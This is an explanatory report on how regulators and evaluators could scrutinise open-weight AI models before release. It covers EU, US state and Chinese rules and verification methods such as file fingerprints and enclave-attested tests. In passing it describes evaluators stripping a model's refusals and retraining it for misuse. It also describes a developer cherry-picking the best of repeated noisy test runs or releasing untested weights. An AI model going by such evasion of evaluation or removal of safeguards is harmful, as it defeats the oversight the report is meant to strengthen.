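The Act has two tiers. The first covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently do a wide range of tasks. The Commission's rough test is whether a model generates language, images or video and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train. The second tier covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. Developers of these models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

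A developer's earliest duty is to notify the European Commission. Under the Commission's *Article 52* (consolidated text of July 2026), it has two weeks to do so from the moment its model meets the condition for systemic risk or "it becomes known that it will be met". The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended other parts of the Act that month but left the two-week limit unchanged. A developer that has reserved enough chips for a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP knows before the run ends that it will cross the threshold. The two weeks can therefore start months before anyone outside the company could query the model.

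According to the Act's recitals, which explain the purpose of its rules, early notice is especially important for models that developers plan to release as open source, because compliance may be harder to achieve after release. The reasoning behind this binding law therefore includes the argument that release cannot be undone.

The notice has to contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition, which could be little more than a compute estimate. A developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the model stays in the higher tier if the Commission rejects its arguments. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It could do this for a distilled model that took little compute to train but was unusually capable, although it would first have to find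 out about the model. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

The public learns less than the Commission, which must publish and update a list of systemic-risk models but may leave out trade secrets and other confidential information.

#### What open-source developers are exempt from

Developers of open-source models don't have to write technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model if they meet certain conditions. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* lists these as a free and open-source licence, no monetisation, and public access to the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. Exempt developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

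K3.1 Pro would probably not qualify for the exemption, because its licence restricts large commercial hosts. The licence matters only for models in the lower tier, since the exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk. Their developers have the same duties whether the models are open or closed.

Most people who modify open models fall outside these rules. As a guide, the Commission treats someone as the developer of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For K3, on the estimate above, that would be about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, far more than it takes to remove its refusals. The threshold spares hobbyists and small firms a lot of paperwork, but it also makes the original developer's evaluation before release the main chance to examine what modified versions could do.

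#### The Code of Practice and who has signed it

A developer can show that it meets its duties by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI or by other adequate means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A developer that signs the Code has to prepare a model report before placing a systemic-risk model on the EU market. The report describes the model, the risks the developer examined, its test results and its reasons for going ahead. The Code also calls for independent evaluators, with exceptions such as models similar to ones already shown to be safe.

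The report goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time the model reaches the market. If a developer launches on an API first, the report is normally due by the day of that launch, because the Act counts API access as placing a model on the market. The AI Office could then read the report during the preview window, while the developer could still withhold the weights.

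However, a signatory that acts in good faith and submits an interim version can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late. A signatory on K3.1 Pro's schedule could have delivered it nine days after the deadline for the weights. This delay does little harm for a closed model, but for an open one the report can arrive too late to be most useful. The Code's drafters recognised that developers can't easily monitor open models. Özcan and colleagues report that the Code encourages these developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on the model.

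The first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral, the main European publisher of open weights. It included none of the main Chinese open-weight developers. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, according to TechCentral.ie, and has since published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a model for programming and largely autonomous tasks. If that model poses systemic risk, Meta still has to evaluate it and reduce the risks, but it has not promised to deliver a model report on a particular day, so the Commission would have to ask for the documents.

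#### Reaching a developer outside Europe

The Act applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. This includes supplying the model for free as part of a commercial activity, and offering it for download. A Chinese company that uploads its weights to Hugging Face can therefore fall under the Act even with no office or paying customers in Europe. Before the upload, it must appoint an authorised representative in the EU, who keeps its documents and answers the AI Office's questions. Open-source developers are exempt from this duty only if their model is in the lower tier.

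Some developers have tried to avoid the EU through their licences. Meta's terms for its multimodal Llama 4 models gave no rights to people and companies based there. Such a clause may change who is legally responsible for a product built on the model, but copies can still reach Europe.

A company that appoints no representative and has no property in the EU is hard to punish. The Commission's best leverage is the company's interest in selling to European customers, which is likely to be stronger for a large firm such as Alibaba than for a small laboratory that only uploads files. Early notice is the hardest duty to enforce, because the Commission may not know that a model exists until it is uploaded.

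#### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, as EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* explains. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission can now demand documents and information. If these are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. TechCentral.ie reports that the Commission can also require assessments before release. This is the only one of the four laws that lets officials examine the model itself, but evaluations are not automatic, and the Commission has to know about the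 model in time.

The Commission can also ask a developer to reduce a risk, restrict access to a model, or withdraw or recall it. For an open model, a recall could remove it only from the developer's own pages and services.

Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Proceedings to impose a fine are slow because the company has a right to see the Commission's preliminary findings and respond to them. But a 2026 implementing regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lets the Commission investigate and request measures before it opens such proceedings. For an open-weight model, a quick request during the preview window would reduce the risk more than a large fine two years later.

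### California's SB 53

California's law has been in force since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the text in a public database of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to exceed that threshold, but it doesn't have to tell anyone at that point.

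The developer must meet the main duty when it deploys the model. Deploying means making a model available to someone else for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Publishing weights clearly counts, because anyone who downloads them can copy and modify them. Launching an API also counts. Giving a model to someone mainly to evaluate or develop it does not, so a developer can send unreleased weights to an outside tester without having to publish anything.

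The developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. A smaller company's report is much like a product description, with the release date, languages, intended uses and any restrictions. Companies that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before must also summarize their assessment of catastrophic risk, its results and how much outsiders took part. Alibaba and Tencent are far above that threshold, while many start-ups that publish weights are below it.

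The words "or at the same time" allow a developer to publish the report and the weights together, leaving outsiders no time to question the assessment before the weights are public. If the developer launches the model on an API first, the report comes before the weights, but the law does not clearly require another report when it uploads the weights. They may be identical to those behind the API, in which case the model is neither new nor modified, even though publishing the weights changes the risk.

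Large developers also have two duties that can inform people before a release. They must publish a general framework describing how they assess catastrophic risk, use outside evaluators and protect unreleased weights. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. These summaries could cover an unreleased model, but the public can't see them.

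The law also protects employees who work on safety if they tell the state's attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public. An engineer who knows that a company is about to publish dangerous weights could report the plan before the release, but this law gives the attorney general no power to block it.

The definition of catastrophic risk partly avoids the problem of a baseline that rises with every release. It covers events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage, through means such as a cyberattack without human oversight or expert-level help with a biological weapon. Developers may leave out the risk from public information only if it is available from a source other than a foundation model (a large, broadly trained AI model). A company therefore can't leave out the risk from its model's answers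 about weapons merely because people can already get them from DeepSeek.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers. The penalty covers missing reports, misleading statements and failure to follow the company's framework. A company that promised to test its open models by retraining them for misuse before publishing them could therefore be fined for skipping the test. But the company writes its own framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

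### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. The stricter version that the governor first signed, in December 2025, prohibited deployments that posed a risk of critical harm, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). That ban would have given the state legal grounds to stop an upload, which neither of the other two state laws does. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that in March 2026 the governor signed an amendment she had negotiated with lawmakers. The amendment removed the ban and, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

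The remaining text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) closely follows California's law, with the same compute threshold, the same definition of "deploy" and the same report at release. Developers must report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, rather than California's 15 days. The shorter deadline makes little difference for an open model, whose developer may first hear of an incident from the news.

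The main addition is a disclosure statement. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed one with a new office in the state's financial regulator. This duty can apply before training begins, but the statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, and nothing about the model. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, which is very little for a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars to train a model. The office can also require additional reports by rule, so it might later ask for release dates or test results.

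Illinois became the third state to act when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require a yearly audit by an independent third party. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), disclosure statements and whistleblower protections start in January 2027, and the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start in January 2028.

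Under the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates final passage, the auditor may not have a financial interest in the company. The auditor gets all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published, and then reports whether the company substantially complied with the law and how good its internal controls are. Within 30 days, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

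An auditor could find, for example, that a company had promised worst-case tests and never ran them. But the auditor checks the company's compliance and doesn't have to test the model. The audit is also yearly rather than timed to releases. If a company published weights in February and its auditor reported in December, the finding would come ten months after the release, too late for that model, though it might improve the tests of the next one.

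The law firms disagree somewhat on how uniform the three laws are. Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine considers the laws similar enough to form a national standard in practice. The second view seems more accurate for open weights, because a developer can't easily keep people in Illinois from downloading a model, and Crowell & Moring read the laws as covering any developer whose models people in states with these laws can use. Federal law could still override them. SB 53, for example, does not apply where it conflicts with federal law.

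### How much outsiders would learn in time

The EU's notice gives officials the most time. In the best case, the Commission learns during training that a large model is coming and asks whether the developer will publish the weights. It could then arrange an evaluation before the release. But neither step follows automatically from the notice, and the Act sets no minimum time between a model report and an upload.

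The American laws mostly require documents at release, which have some value even if they come out with the weights. A company that must publish a risk assessment has to carry one out, and it can be fined for misleading people about the result. Readers can later compare the assessment with what they find in the weights, which they can't do with a closed model. This makes the developer more accountable for its next release but can't change the current one.

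States could make the reports more useful with a small amendment requiring large developers to publish the risk assessment at least 30 days before they upload weights, even if the model is already on an API. Developers could offer API access during that time, and the $500 million revenue threshold would exempt small companies.

The threshold is a harder problem. California's legislators wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged in the law that these companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks too. Most leading open-weight models are a few months behind the frontier. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would cover many of them, along with models that can do little harm. A power to designate individual models, like the Commission's, would be more precise, but the state would need an office with enough expertise to recognise a dangerous one.

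| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | US order of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | Starts January 2027, audits from 2028 | Revoked January 2025 |
| Trigger | More than 10^25 FLOP, or designation | More than 10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500 million revenue | Same as California | Same as California | More than 10^26 operations, less for biological models |
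| Earliest notice | Within two weeks of knowing the model will cross the line | None about a planned model; periodic summaries of internal-use risk | Company details before development | Company details before development | While planning or carrying out training |
| Due at release | Model report from signatories of the Code, possibly 15 business days later | Transparency report | Transparency report | Transparency report | No separate report |
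| Who receives it | The Commission; the public gets a list of models | The public; a state office for internal-use summaries | The public and a state office | The public, a state agency and the auditor | The Commerce Department |
| Official access to the model | On request, for an evaluation | None | None | None; the auditor sees company materials | None; test results only |
| Open weights | Exemption lost with systemic risk | No exemption | No exemption | No exemption | No exemption |
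| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | None in the order itself |

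## China's registration and licensing of model exports

Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models, and officials in Washington and Brussels have little power over these companies before a release. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries issued Announcement 48, which requires companies to register before they export certain AI technologies, including model weights. The ministries also proposed requiring a licence for these exports later. Chinese officials can therefore learn of an upload before anyone abroad does, but a registration contains little of the information about the model that an evaluator would want.

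### A draft list and a rule already in force

Since 2001 the Chinese government has kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Announcement 48 came with a draft list of 40 additions, 23 of them in AI and the rest in solar power and biomedicine. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, the ministries want to ban exports of 14 and require licences for the other 26.

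The public could comment on the list until 15 November, and the proposed bans and licences are not binding until the ministries adopt a final version. The registration rule, however, took effect on the day of the announcement and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. It also covers exports that were already under way. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, found no earlier revision with a similar interim rule, and thinks the government wants better data on exports before deciding what to license.

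### Which models the draft covers

Press accounts differ on which models need an export licence. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, reports that exporters need one for a model that has at least 2 trillion parameters (weights) and was trained on "important data", or for a model that ranks among the world's top ten. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by KSAT, gives the same two thresholds but omits the data condition. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, adds a third threshold for training compute.

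The draft entry treats the thresholds as alternatives, according to both ChinaTalk and Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a Beijing law firm's analysis of the annex. A model needs a licence if it meets any one of these conditions:

- at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- "global leading" capability, which a note defines as a place in the top ten of public rankings

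Separate entries cover training data. The ministries would ban exports of models trained on China's "core data" and require a licence for those trained on "important data", which the cyberspace regulator defines broadly as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters would therefore need a licence even if its developer had used no important data, though under Bloomberg's reading it would need one only if it also ranked in the top ten.

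A developer can use a little important data without triggering that entry if it makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data and doesn't substantially improve the ability to develop core technology in the field concerned. The developer must also take security measures and prevent the model from reproducing the data. If officials count the share in tokens, a training set of 30 trillion tokens could include 30 billion tokens of important data, as much text as a few hundred thousand books. Important data that anyone can lawfully obtain doesn't count.

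No released Chinese model currently meets the compute threshold. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. Four models met the parameter threshold as of October: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. A threshold on total parameters suits Chinese models better because many of them, like K3, use only a small part of their weights for each token, which keeps their training compute low. But a company could avoid this threshold by limiting its model to 1.9 trillion parameters.

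The top-ten condition is the vaguest. A model can qualify on overall performance, specialised skills, worldwide use, safety, training efficiency or other measures, and the draft does not name a ranking body. Top-ten lists for the five named measures alone could include up to 50 different models. The condition is also awkward to apply before release, because a model that nobody outside the company has used can't appear in a public ranking. Rankings may appear during the preview window if the developer launches the model on an API first, but a developer that publishes the weights on launch day has to guess whether the model will qualify.

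### When an upload counts as an export

A file of weights doesn't pass through customs, so the ministry had to explain what counts as exporting one. According to its published answers to questions, reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), restricted technology is exported when it moves from inside China to outside. Under the interim rule, a company must register before it transfers ownership of listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or lets a foreign party take control of the technology's owner. The ministry can require registration in other cases too.

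Jincheng Tongda & Neal gives the licensing of model weights as an example of the second case. Uploading weights to Hugging Face under an open licence fits too, because people everywhere can then use them. The ministry didn't mention uploads to a Chinese hub such as ModelScope in its answers, but they would probably count as well if the licence is open to foreigners.

The final rules, if the ministries adopt them as proposed, would treat the same restricted model differently depending on how the company supplies it:

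| How people abroad get the model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Through an API, an app, a website or an online software service | Not an export of the model |
| As a lightweight version on a phone or other device | Not an export of the model, though the ministry hasn't defined "lightweight" in detail |
| On the company's own cloud servers abroad | Export, with an automatic licence |
| As weights delivered to a particular foreign customer | Export, with an ordinary licence |
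| As newly published open weights | Export, with an automatic licence |
| As weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

The ministry says that automatic licensing will essentially let companies export as soon as they file. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn that companies can't rely on this yet, because the arrangement is only in the draft rules. Alex Colville, the ASPI analyst, said it was unclear what immediate clearance would mean in practice, according to Shivam. He also expected that the new requirements could delay or prevent partnerships in which foreign cloud companies host the most capable Chinese models.

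The controls don't cover published weights, so officials can act on a model only before its first upload. ChinaTalk points out that this gives companies a reason to rush to release large models before the rules are final.

### The first registrations

On 22 October, six days after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed the procedures for open-sourcing their models and licensing them abroad. *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by The Business Times, called this approval, but the post described a registration. Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026) notes that the post identified no model versions, destination countries or individual documents.

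The next day, MiniMax said it had registered the open-source release and overseas licensing of some recent and some upcoming models, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. The ministry therefore knew about at least some MiniMax models before the public could download them.

By ChinaTalk's count, neither company had released a model above 2 trillion parameters. They may have registered because of a top-ten ranking, because an upcoming model would exceed that size, or as a precaution. Exporters have to judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list, and registering unnecessarily seems less risky than failing to register when required.

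Moonshot's K3.1 Pro is a better test of whether the interim rule delays the release of large models. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, well over the threshold. Moonshot still published the weights by the date it had promised, releasing them on 4 November, less than three weeks after the rule took effect.

The consultation closed on 15 November. The interim registration continues until a final catalogue is issued, and the announcement gave no date for that. Chinese developers have continued to publish weights. At the end of November, unwire.hk's *中國電信用華為晶片預訓練 Xing4.1-Preview 動用 8,192 顆* (2026) reported on an open-weight model from the state-owned company China Telecom, pre-trained on 8,192 Huawei chips. The model has 285 billion parameters, about a seventh of the threshold, so its release is little evidence of how officials will treat the largest models.

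### A release of 2.8 trillion parameters, step by step

Suppose a Beijing company has finished a model of that size. It used 2 × 10^25 FLOP and no important data, and it plans to launch the model on its API and publish the weights eleven days later.

The company needs to register for the upload but not for the API launch, because using a model over the internet transfers none of the listed technology. It checks the draft list, sees that the model exceeds 2 trillion parameters and registers on the commerce ministry's online platform. If it also plans to publish a technical report and the software it uses to run the model, as Moonshot did with K3, it should check those against the list too, since the draft covers training methods, source code and ways of speeding up a model.

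According to etnet's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026), the company has to supply:

- basic details of the exporter and the recipient
- the destination country or region
- the technology and its use
- the expected value of the export

ChinaTalk also lists questions about the technology's catalogue code, its secrecy grade and the circumstances of any export made without a contract. Most of these questions suit a sale to one known customer, but anyone anywhere can download an openly released model for free.

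The registration goes to the commerce ministry. The ministry's Security and Control Bureau collected the public comments on the draft (IT之家, *商务部、科技部拟修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》，增列部分人工智能、生物医药、光伏技术*, 2026), so the bureau probably has a leading role. Licensing would later involve both provincial and central authorities, according to ChinaTalk.

Registration does not involve asking for permission, and the published terms include no waiting period, so officials who object to a release would have to use other powers. Under the Foreign Trade Law, the commerce ministry can temporarily ban or restrict the export of a technology outside the catalogue with the approval of the State Council, China's cabinet, according to Mondaq's *AI出海与出口管制*. The government has also shown that it will intervene in individual cases. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI agent start-up that had moved from China to Singapore,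 but a Chinese security review led to the deal being reversed.

Under the final rules, the company would need a licence but should get one automatically because the release is open source. A ban would presumably override the automatic licence. The draft would ban exports of technology for AI-driven generation of malicious code and require a licence for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery. Either entry might cover a general model that is very good at hacking. Jincheng Tongda & Neal advise companies to consider a technology's measured abilities, actual functions and intended use, not just its label. Developers therefore have a legal reason to remove attack material from training, as Moonshot and Tencent recently did.

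The reported filing items don't include a safety test. The company doesn't have to say how easily others could remove the model's refusals, what the model could do after retraining, or whether an outsider has examined it. The top-ten condition covers safety, but a high safety ranking makes a model more likely to need a licence. The drafters seem to have treated safety as another field where Chinese technology might lead.

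### Security, leverage or the end of open releases

The commerce ministry presents the controls as a security measure. In Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a spokesperson warned that terrorists or other hostile groups could use technology for writing malicious code to attack infrastructure, defence industries and government systems. The cyber entries fit this aim well, but the treatment of open models does not. A company that sells weights to one identified foreign customer would need an ordinary licence, while a company that gives the same weights to everyone, including that customer, would get a licence automatically. If officials were mainly worried about misuse, they would review open releases most closely, because those can't be reversed.

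Industrial policy explains more of the draft. ChinaTalk describes the catalogue as a toolbox of technologies that other countries depend on, which in recent years meant rare earths, magnets and battery materials. It says the entry on large models is mainly meant to protect intellectual property, though it also quotes Xi Jinping, China's leader, as saying that such protection bears on national security. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told Bloomberg that the government was targeting industries where China has a growing edge. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia saw the draft as a response to Western demands for technological sovereignty.

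The problem with this explanation is that officials gain no bargaining power from an open-weight model that has already been widely downloaded. They could gain some from the next model in a Chinese series, if foreign companies have come to rely on the series and officials can end automatic licensing for it.

Some people therefore fear that the rules are a first step towards ending open releases. Bloomberg wrote that the rules could limit access to China's most advanced models. The share of models that need a licence will also grow if developers build the larger models they have planned. Alibaba said in September that it would develop models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. Yuyuan Tantian replied that the catalogue was meant to "define boundaries rather than simply restrict the export of AI technology".

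So far the evidence favours that reply. Two companies registered within a week, and Moonshot published one of the world's largest open-weight models on schedule. But these cases fall under the registration rule, and nobody has yet tested the licences. The system also gives officials a list of who is exporting what and a legal point at which to refuse, so they could become stricter later. If a developer filed for an open release and waited weeks for an answer, that would suggest the policy was changing.

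### Alibaba's missing weights

Alibaba's launch of its latest flagship Qwen model without published weights may look like such a sign. Alibaba is the largest Chinese publisher of open models by downloads, and it had reason to expect the controls. The press reported in July that regulators were discussing export controls on advanced models with the main AI companies. According to etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026), officials began drafting the controls in the first half of the year, consulted leading companies and changed the draft in response to their suggestions.

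This shows that the rules could have influenced Alibaba, but it doesn't show that they did. Keeping weights private also stops rivals from hosting the model, which is reason enough for American developers to do it without any Chinese rule. Moonshot faced the same parameter threshold and released its weights anyway. If the controls had made open releases too difficult, several companies would likely have stopped at about the same time. A statement from Alibaba or a record of a refused registration would be much better evidence than the timing.

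### Who learns what

The Chinese government now learns the release plan, the size of the company's claim on foreign users and perhaps something about the technology. It doesn't automatically get test results or access to the model. If the company releases the model through an API first, a foreign institute might know more about the model's abilities than the ministry does, because the institute can start testing at launch, before the company registers the upload.

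Foreign evaluators learn nothing from the registration unless Chinese officials or the company share it. The dialogue between the United States and China doesn't clearly change this. KSAT reports progress in talks on AI safety and governance and on a channel for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. A planned release is not an incident, and the channel as described doesn't require either government to announce releases. The governments could still add releases to the agenda, since China's commerce ministry says the country wants to work with others to counter the spread of AI and the loss of control over it.

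The controls may also make deeper access harder. If a Chinese developer sent unpublished weights to UK AISI or CAISI, it would be licensing technology for use abroad, so it would have to register first and might later need a licence. The automatic licence for open-source releases would not obviously apply to a private transfer. The ministry promises similar treatment for joint research that uses foreign resources. That might cover a shared evaluation, but the ministry hasn't said that it does. Testers could avoid much of the problem by working remotely on the developer's servers in China, because the weights would stay there.

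## Checking a developer's claims without relying on its word

Chinese officials who receive an export registration learn that a developer plans to publish a model, but the registration gives them no way to check what the developer says about it. People who read a safety report published under an American state law are in much the same position. They have to take the developer's word for three things:

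- that it disclosed every large training run, including runs for models it has kept to itself
- that the model it tested is the one it released
- that it ran the tests as described and reported all the results

Sometimes there is no report to check. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing. Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba published open models of similar capability within weeks, without presenting comparable evaluations.

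### Full access on the developer's premises

Evaluators can run their own tests, with full access to the weights, instead of relying on the developer's. The UK AI Security Institute recommends this for open models.

In a full-access audit, the developer sets aside machines in its own data centre and loads the version of the model it intends to release. The evaluators run their tests, remove the model's refusals and retrain a copy to perform harmful tasks. They can take away their scores and notes, but not the weights. The audit shows how that version behaves and what a skilled person could do with it if they set out to misuse it. It doesn't cover models the developer didn't mention, and the developer could still release a different version afterwards.

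Retraining a large model requires expensive hardware. Retraining every weight by the usual method takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so a model with 2.8 trillion weights needs about 45 terabytes, or more than 300 of Nvidia's H200 chips. Few evaluators own that many, so they have a practical reason to work where the developer already has them. Training a small adapter takes far fewer chips.

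Evaluators have done parts of such an audit on real models. CAISI tests closed models with their safeguards removed, and four outside organisations tested Thinking Machines' Inkling before its release, though the company itself did the retraining for misuse. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) says that evaluators get direct access to weights for some high-stakes tests, mostly when they have close ties to the developer. There seems to be no public account of an outside team retraining a leading open-weight model for misuse before its release.

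### Matching the tested files to the published ones

Evaluators can compare fingerprints of the files to show that a developer released the same model they tested. A fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character code for a file of any size. Changing "hello" to "Hello" changes the start of the code from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 code.

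Suppose a developer is about to publish a model the size of Kimi K3, whose weights come in 96 files:

1. The developer freezes the candidate and copies the 96 files to the machines where the evaluators will work.
2. The evaluators calculate the 96 fingerprints themselves. At a gigabyte per second, 1.56 terabytes takes about 26 minutes.
3. They test the model in those files and publish the list of fingerprints with a date. Nobody can work out the weights from the list.
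4. After the upload, anyone can download the files, calculate the fingerprints and compare them with the list.

The evaluators have to do the second step on the files they test. If the developer just emails them a list of fingerprints, the list could come from a different model. Someone who can reach the model only through an API can't make this check, because they don't have the files.

| What the developer publishes | Result of the comparison | What it means |
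|---|---|---|
| The 96 tested files | All match | The released weights are the tested ones |
| The model after another day of training | Few or none match | The weights changed, by an unknown amount |
| A compressed version | None match | The tests covered a different version |
| The same weights divided into 48 files | None match | A false alarm, because only the packaging changed |
| The tested files and a new adapter | The 96 files match | Nobody has tested the model with the adapter |

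Mistral Large 4 would have correctly failed this check, because Mistral trained it further between the preview and the release. But a mismatch can't show whether such a change matters, because changing one weight out of trillions alters a file's fingerprint as completely as a month of training does.

Compression is the most likely cause of an innocent mismatch. Evaluators who tested K3.1 Pro at two bytes per weight, for example, couldn't match it to the half-byte version. The simplest solution is to test and fingerprint each version the developer plans to publish. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes fingerprinting a model's components separately, so that people need to recheck only the ones that changed. This helps after a small edit, but compressing or retraining the whole model changes nearly every component.

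A match shows that two sets of files are identical, not that they are safe. If the tests missed a dangerous ability, the published model has it too, and the fingerprints will still match. A fingerprint also doesn't reveal what data a model learned from. Outsiders can check ordinary software by rebuilding it from its source code and comparing the results. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that this doesn't work for trained models, because repeating the training would not produce exactly the same weights.

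Researchers have proposed keeping records during training instead. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype platform that does this. An engineer submits the data and settings, and the platform runs the training and signs a list of fingerprints for every input and output. The platform holds the single signing key, so the records are only as trustworthy as whoever runs it.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way to recheck part of a fine-tuning run. The developer records fingerprints during training. A verifier then picks a few layers and training steps, loads the saved numbers and repeats the calculation. Because training never repeats exactly, the verifier accepts a result that is close enough. The method cannot detect a run that the developer carried out elsewhere and didn't record.

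### Tests that sign their own record

Before release, the developer of an open-weight model may not want to show outsiders the weights, and evaluators may not want to show the developer their test questions. If the questions end up in training data, the model can learn the answers, which makes the test useless.

A secure enclave can keep both private. It is a protected area of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in memory, so that even the company running the machine can't read it. In a process called attestation, the chip uses a secret key built in by its manufacturer to sign a fingerprint of the software running inside, which people elsewhere can check before they send in anything confidential.

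Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used an enclave to produce a signed record of a safety test. The developer and the auditor each send in encrypted files, the enclave runs the test, and it then publishes:

sign[H(M), H(T), H(Q), R]

Here M is the model, T is the test program, Q is the set of questions, H is the fingerprint of each, and R is the result. Nobody can later attach the result to another model or an easier set of questions without invalidating the signature. The enclave can also compress a model and sign a record linking the fingerprints of the two versions. This record shows which original the compressed version came from, but not that the two behave alike.

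They tried this on a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. Their enclave had no graphics chip, so it produced fewer than two tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics chip. Running the model in the enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on the graphics chip. They expected newer chips to reduce the overhead to about five times the normal cost.

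*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that hardware able to check whether a model is the same in training, evaluation and deployment was one to four years away. The check for evaluation became possible within that time. In November 2026, Trask and colleagues reported what they believe is the first test of one organisation's advanced private model on another's private questions in an enclave. They ran Google's closed model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one Nvidia H100 chip and tested it with unused questions from MLCommons, an industry group that makes benchmarks. Singapore's AI safety institute also ran its own set of questions on harmful content in a local context. An earlier trial, in 2024, used only GPT-2 and five questions.

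The encryption slowed the computation by less than 5%. Legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. The pilot fell short of its own design, in which both sides approve all the code or restrict hidden parts to harmless operations. Some of Google's code was too hard to convert, so AVERI, the non-profit that evaluated the answers, agreed to proceed without seeing all of it. Google also owned the model, ran the cloud service and operated the system that verified the enclave's signature. These arrangements are reasonable for a first trial but offer weak protection against a company that wants to cheat.

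An enclave proves that a particular test ran on a particular model, but not that the test was any good or that the developer published every attempt. If a model passes a noisy test one time in four, a developer that runs it ten times and publishes only the best result will get a pass about 94% of the time. To prevent this, a public log would have to list every test when it starts.

Size is another obstacle for open models. K3 needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, while the Google pilot used one smaller chip. Trask and colleagues name encrypted clusters of many machines as a next step.

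### Evaluators inside the company

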